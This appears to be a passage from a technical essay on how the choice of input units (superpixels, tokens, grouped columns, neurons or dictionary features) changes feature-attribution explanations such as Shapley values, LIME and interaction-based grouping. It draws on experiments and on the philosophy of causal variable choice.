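But the model's inputs are also the result of choices. If a developer shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, each pixel the network receives stands for about 240 original pixels. Two language models with different tokenizers divide the same sentence in different places, so their scores can't be matched token by token.

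Even two models that always give the same answer can have different inputs. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, describe a table with three columns of ones and zeros, in which the second and third columns always agree. One model receives all three columns and outputs the first plus the third. Another receives only the first and third and outputs the same sum. Suppose that each column is 1 half of the time, that the first is independent of the others, and that the explained row has a 1 in every column. If the explainer averages over the likely values of the missing columns, given the known ones, the Shapley values are:

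| Columns the model receives | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First and third | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The first column ranks above the third in one explanation and ties with it in the other. Sivill and Flach write that the second and third columns would each score higher than the first, but the formula gives each of them half the first column's score. Their main point still holds, because the ranking depends on whether a redundant column counts as a unit. Replacing missing values with zeros would solve this problem by giving the unused second column a score of zero, but the explainer would then test the model on rows where the two identical columns differ, which never happens in the data.

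The model's inputs are also often hard to read, and what counts as readable depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a specialist may understand a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, while others may prefer a short list of weighted features.

### Choosing units by a quality score

An explainer could try several sets of units and keep the one that does best on a test. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly propose, for surrogate models, estimating fidelity on LIME's samples and using the result to select a suitable type of explanation. This is less reliable for selecting units, because their number and shape affect the test itself.

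An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be useless. If the whole image is one unit, the explainer can produce only two inputs, the image and a blank. A straight line fits two points exactly, so the surrogate makes no errors, but the explanation shows only how the model's output for the image differs from its output for a blank.

Insertion and deletion scores have a similar problem. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an object that fills a quarter of the picture is fully visible, and 0 otherwise. One explainer uses 4 units of equal size, and the object exactly fills one of them. Another uses 100, and the object fills 25 of them. Both explainers rank the object's units first, so neither ranking could be improved. The table shows the average output over all steps, including the start.

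| Number of units | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The fine cut scores better on deletion because covering 1% of the picture is enough to hide part of the object, while the coarse cut scores better on insertion because it uncovers the whole object in one step. These differences come entirely from the size of the units. Real measurements conflict too, as in the study of scanned documents, where a different segmentation scored best on each of three measures.

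Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested 14 explanation methods on eight collections of images and found that most quality scores correlated only weakly with one another. On larger photographs, methods that produce coarse maps did well on some scores, and several methods that produce fine maps did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest granularity as a possible reason, but this remains a guess because the methods also differ in other ways.

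Tests that remove parts of an input also need their own units. Gevaert and colleagues used one deletion test that hides single pixels and another that hides about 100 SLIC superpixels. They point out that a map can do well on the first by finding a few pixels that disrupt the model, yet do badly on the second. Coarse maps do not always win the superpixel test. In one comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM's coarse maps beat DeepSHAP's fine maps on most scores but clearly lost on the superpixel test.

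A quality score can still help identify a bad partition, such as one whose ranking predicts the model's behaviour no better than a random order. Comparisons are also fairer if every surrogate has to predict the outputs for the same altered pictures, but the chosen size and shape of the alterations can favour one partition over another.

### Grouping inputs that interact

A more principled approach is to choose units based on how parts of the input jointly affect the model's output. If two words affect the output only together, they form one unit, and if their effects add up, they stay separate.

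Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this idea in a method called Archipelago. It starts from small units, such as words, and tests every pair. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the units in $S$ are on. For units $i$ and $j$ and a set $C$ of other units that are on, the joint effect is

$$\delta_{ij}(C)=v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C\cup\{j\})+v(C)$$

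It is zero if the effect of $i$ is the same with and without $j$. Archipelago then works as follows:

1. Compute the joint effect of each pair twice, once with all other units on and once with all of them off. Square the two results and average them.
2. Select the pairs with the strongest joint effects and merge pairs that share a unit. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" interacts with "good", all three words form one group.
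3. Score each group by the output when only that group is on, minus the output when everything is off.

In the earlier "not good" example, the joint effect is −0.6, so the two words form a group, and the group scores −0.3.

Tsang and colleagues use the joint effect to find the groups but not to score them, because its sign can mislead. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the output by 0.4 on their own, but together they lower it by only 0.5. Their joint effect is +0.3, although both words are negative. Archipelago instead gives the pair a score of −0.5.

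Testing each pair in only two contexts saves a lot of work, but it can miss a joint effect that appears only when some of the other units are on and the rest are off. Tsang and colleagues assume such effects are unlikely.

Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, looks for the same kind of group with fewer tests. It tests one unit for a joint effect with all the remaining units at once. If it finds one, it splits the remaining units in half and repeats the test until it has found the individual units involved. It then adds them to the group and checks whether the enlarged group interacts with anything else. The number of tests grows roughly with $n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of units. For 1,000 columns, this is about 10,000 (with base-2 logarithms), compared with 499,500 pairs.

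Testing many units at once can miss joint effects, because opposite effects can cancel out. If the output is $x_1x_2-x_1x_3$ and all three values are 1, a test of the first column against the other two detects no joint effect when the replacement values are 0. Sivill and Flach sample the values for their tests from the data, so a test on another row could reveal the effects.

Grouping can make the ranking more informative. In one example, the output is $x_1+2x_2x_3$, all three values are 1 and the replacement values are 0. The three columns tie, each with a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets puts the second and third columns in one group with a score of 2, which shows that changing either of them has twice the effect of changing the first. Grouping can also solve the problem of the redundant column. If the explainer averages over likely values, the two identical columns form one group with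 a score of 0.5, the same as the first column, whether or not the model receives the extra copy.

When a model separates into groups with no joint effects between them, there is a strong case for using those groups as the units. Sivill and Flach prove that each group's score is then its Shapley value. A group has the same effect whichever other groups are on, so its Banzhaf value and leave-one-out score are also the same, and the choice of scoring method no longer matters. If a user merges two groups, their scores add up.

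### When everything interacts

Many models do not separate in this way. If every unit interacts with every other, there is only one group, and its score is the whole difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a blank. That score is correct, but it does not show which part mattered. Sivill and Flach define their method only for models that separate into at least two groups.

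A few joint effects are enough to cause this, because interacting pairs that share a unit merge into one group. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, and 49 interacting pairs can link all fifty. In a deep network, most pairs probably have at least a tiny joint effect, so the result depends on how strong an effect must be to count. Shapley Sets has a threshold for this. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a newer method for finding interacting sets in images, fixed the number of sets at five when it ran Archipelago for comparison. With either setting, the user is again choosing the granularity.

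Joint effects also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose two words each raise the log-odds of "positive" by 2, starting from 0. Their effects add up on this scale, so the words stay separate. The model's probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. On the probability scale, the joint effect is about −0.28, so the same words would form a group. Tsang and colleagues use the raw class score rather than the probability, which is reasonable but is another choice that affects the grouping.

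Finally, both methods need units to start from. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels, so testing every pair is practical only with larger starting units, such as superpixels. If a starting unit contains both the edge of an object and some of its background, merging cannot separate them.

Grouping by interaction is still the best of these replies because it uses evidence about the model and sometimes gives a clear answer, but it does not work for every model.

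### What to conclude when granularities disagree

An explainer can report several sets of units instead of choosing one. If a coarse and a fine explanation highlight the same content, the conclusion does not depend on the choice between those two. It could still be wrong if both miss the same thing, and someone who wants to mislead can choose which granularities to report.

Disagreement is informative if the fine units fit exactly inside the coarse ones. Otherwise, moved borders could also explain the difference. The table applies to Shapley values.

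| Pattern | Likely reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A region scores high, but all its parts score low | The model needs several parts together, any one part is enough, or many small effects add up | Show each part alone, then hide each part alone |
| A region scores near zero, but its parts have large scores | The parts have opposite effects | Hide each part separately |
| The parts' scores add up to the region's score, but the ranking changes | The region is spread over several units | Compare totals for the same content |
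| Splitting one region changes the score of another | The two regions have a joint effect | Hide each region alone, then both |

Small or unstable differences can also come from sampling error, so the explainer should first repeat both explanations with more samples.

Suppose the coarse explanation ranks B above A and the fine one ranks A above every part of B. Both rankings can be correct, so a reader should not average them or assume that the finer one is more accurate. "A matters more than B" is too vague here to be true or false. The reader should replace it with claims about the effect of hiding specific content, such as "hiding all of B lowers the output more than hiding all of A" and "hiding one half of B is enough to remove B's effect". The explainer can test each claim with a few runs of the model. If a decision depends on which ranking is right, the reader has to return to the question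 the explanation was meant to answer.

### The same problem in causal explanation

Philosophers of science face a similar choice when they explain events by their causes. In *The problem of variable choice*, Woodward (2016) observes that many methods for finding causes lead to different conclusions depending on which variables a researcher uses. But he assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and he defends several criteria for choosing them. He takes an interventionist approach, understanding causes through what would happen if someone changed them. Explainers work in a similar way when they switch units off and record the output.

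Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, discusses how two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that there is no single correct set, which makes the choice look harder. The choice also affects the scores. Suppose a model outputs a person's income, in thousands, and the person has an income of 50 and savings of 10. With zeros as replacement values, income scores 50 and savings score 0. Another analyst describes the same person by the total of the two amounts, 60, and the gap between them, 40. The output is half the total plus half the gap, so the total scores 30 and the gap scores 20. Both descriptions are complete and both explanations are correct, but only the first makes it clear that savings don't affect the output.

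Eberhardt asks how far we can choose between such sets by considering whether someone can intervene on the variables and whether the resulting description is simpler. Both considerations favour income and savings in this example. That description needs only one variable to give the output, and a bank can change a person's recorded savings without changing the income, but it cannot change the total without changing at least one of the two amounts.

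It also matters for explainers whether a unit can be changed in a clearly defined way. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which is ambiguous to change because a person's total can rise through more "good" cholesterol or more "bad" cholesterol, with different effects on health. Bins have the same problem, because an age can leave its range by going up or down.

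Criteria of this kind may still fail to select the right level of detail. If a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card, "the card was scarlet" is a more specific explanation than necessary, and "the card was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or someone offered it food" is too broad. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionist criteria tend to miss the right level and sometimes recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. Defenders of the approach dispute this. Interaction-based grouping has the same weakness when it merges a whole picture into one unit.

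*A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* favours more practical reasons for choosing variables, such as the limits of the available measurements and techniques. Some of these reasons also apply to explainers. If a user can run a model only 1,000 times, 50 units are easier to justify than 5,000. But a superpixel algorithm is not suitable just because it is the default in a software package.

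### Criteria that conflict

The experiments and the philosophical work suggest five criteria for good units:

- *Readable.* The intended reader recognises the unit and knows what it refers to.
- *Removable.* There is a clear way to switch the unit off that leaves an input the model can process sensibly.
- *Stable.* Repeated runs and small changes to the input produce similar units and scores.
- *Close to what the model uses.* The unit does not mix evidence that the model treats differently, and its borders do not cut through evidence that the model uses as a whole.
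- *Able to express the behaviour.* Switching units on and off changes whatever drives the prediction.

No set of units is best on all five criteria. Using fewer units helps stability, but separating pieces of evidence that a model treats differently may take hundreds.

Readable units can fail to match how the model works, as with whole organs whose parts have opposite effects, but some units are both readable and close to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of its test data. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of these were in the atheism class. Single words worked well as units here because the classifier itself used single words. Whole messages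 or topics would probably have hidden the fault.

Choosing units that are easy to remove can conflict with choosing units that are easy to read or precise. An object is easy to read, but covering it can leave a visible outline, and a single atom is precise but hard to remove cleanly.

The weight each criterion deserves depends on what the explanation is for. A person who receives a loan decision needs readable units. A developer looking for an unknown fault can accept strange units, as long as they can express the fault.

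### A cue that no superpixel can capture

Failing the last criterion, unlike failing the others, can make an explanation useless however well it does on the rest. An example from Ribeiro and colleagues is a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Sepia is a brownish tint that covers the whole picture.

The failure depends on the removal rule. If LIME fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour, the fill is also sepia. Every altered picture keeps the tint, the model outputs "retro" each time, and all the scores are zero. The surrogate predicts this constant output without error, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

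Suppose a model outputs the share of a picture that is sepia, and the whole picture has a sepia tint. Filling a superpixel with grey removes the tint there, so each superpixel's score is its share of the area. A large sky then ranks first even though its content is irrelevant. Smaller superpixels do not help, because at the limit every pixel has the same tiny score.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish this from a second problem, in which the model is too irregular for a linear surrogate to fit, even close to the explained input. A more flexible surrogate could help with this second problem but not with the sepia model, because no combination of superpixels represents "the same picture without the tint".

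The explainer needs a different kind of unit, such as the tint of the whole photograph. Converting the photograph to neutral colours switches this unit off and leaves every shape in place. If the answer "retro" then disappears, the tint matters. But the tint covers the same pixels as the superpixels, so the two kinds of unit overlap. Covering a patch with grey also removes its tint, so the explainer needs a rule for samples in which both units are off.

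The larger difficulty is that someone has to suspect the tint first. One warning sign is that the model is very confident although every unit scores close to zero. Another is that the scores follow the size of the units. Either is a good reason to try changing colour, texture or sharpness across the whole picture, but neither proves that the units are wrong. Leave-one-out scores can also be near zero when many patches carry the same evidence.

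### Units inside a network

Researchers face the same choice when they explain a network's internal workings. The obvious units are neurons, each of which computes a single number, but some neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. An alternative is to learn dictionary features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new images matched them. For the network ResNet50, people were right 85.1% of the time with dictionary features and 76.2% with neurons. For VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%, so ResNet50 looks easier to interpret only if the units are dictionary features. But sparse autoencoders, the small networks that learn these features, do not produce a unique set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the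 Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that changing only the random seed left just 30% of the features in common in one case. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) split an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and suggests choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. In late 2026, some researchers argued for returning to neurons, which need no second network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but adds that this figure depends partly on what counts as "one thing". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two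 unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
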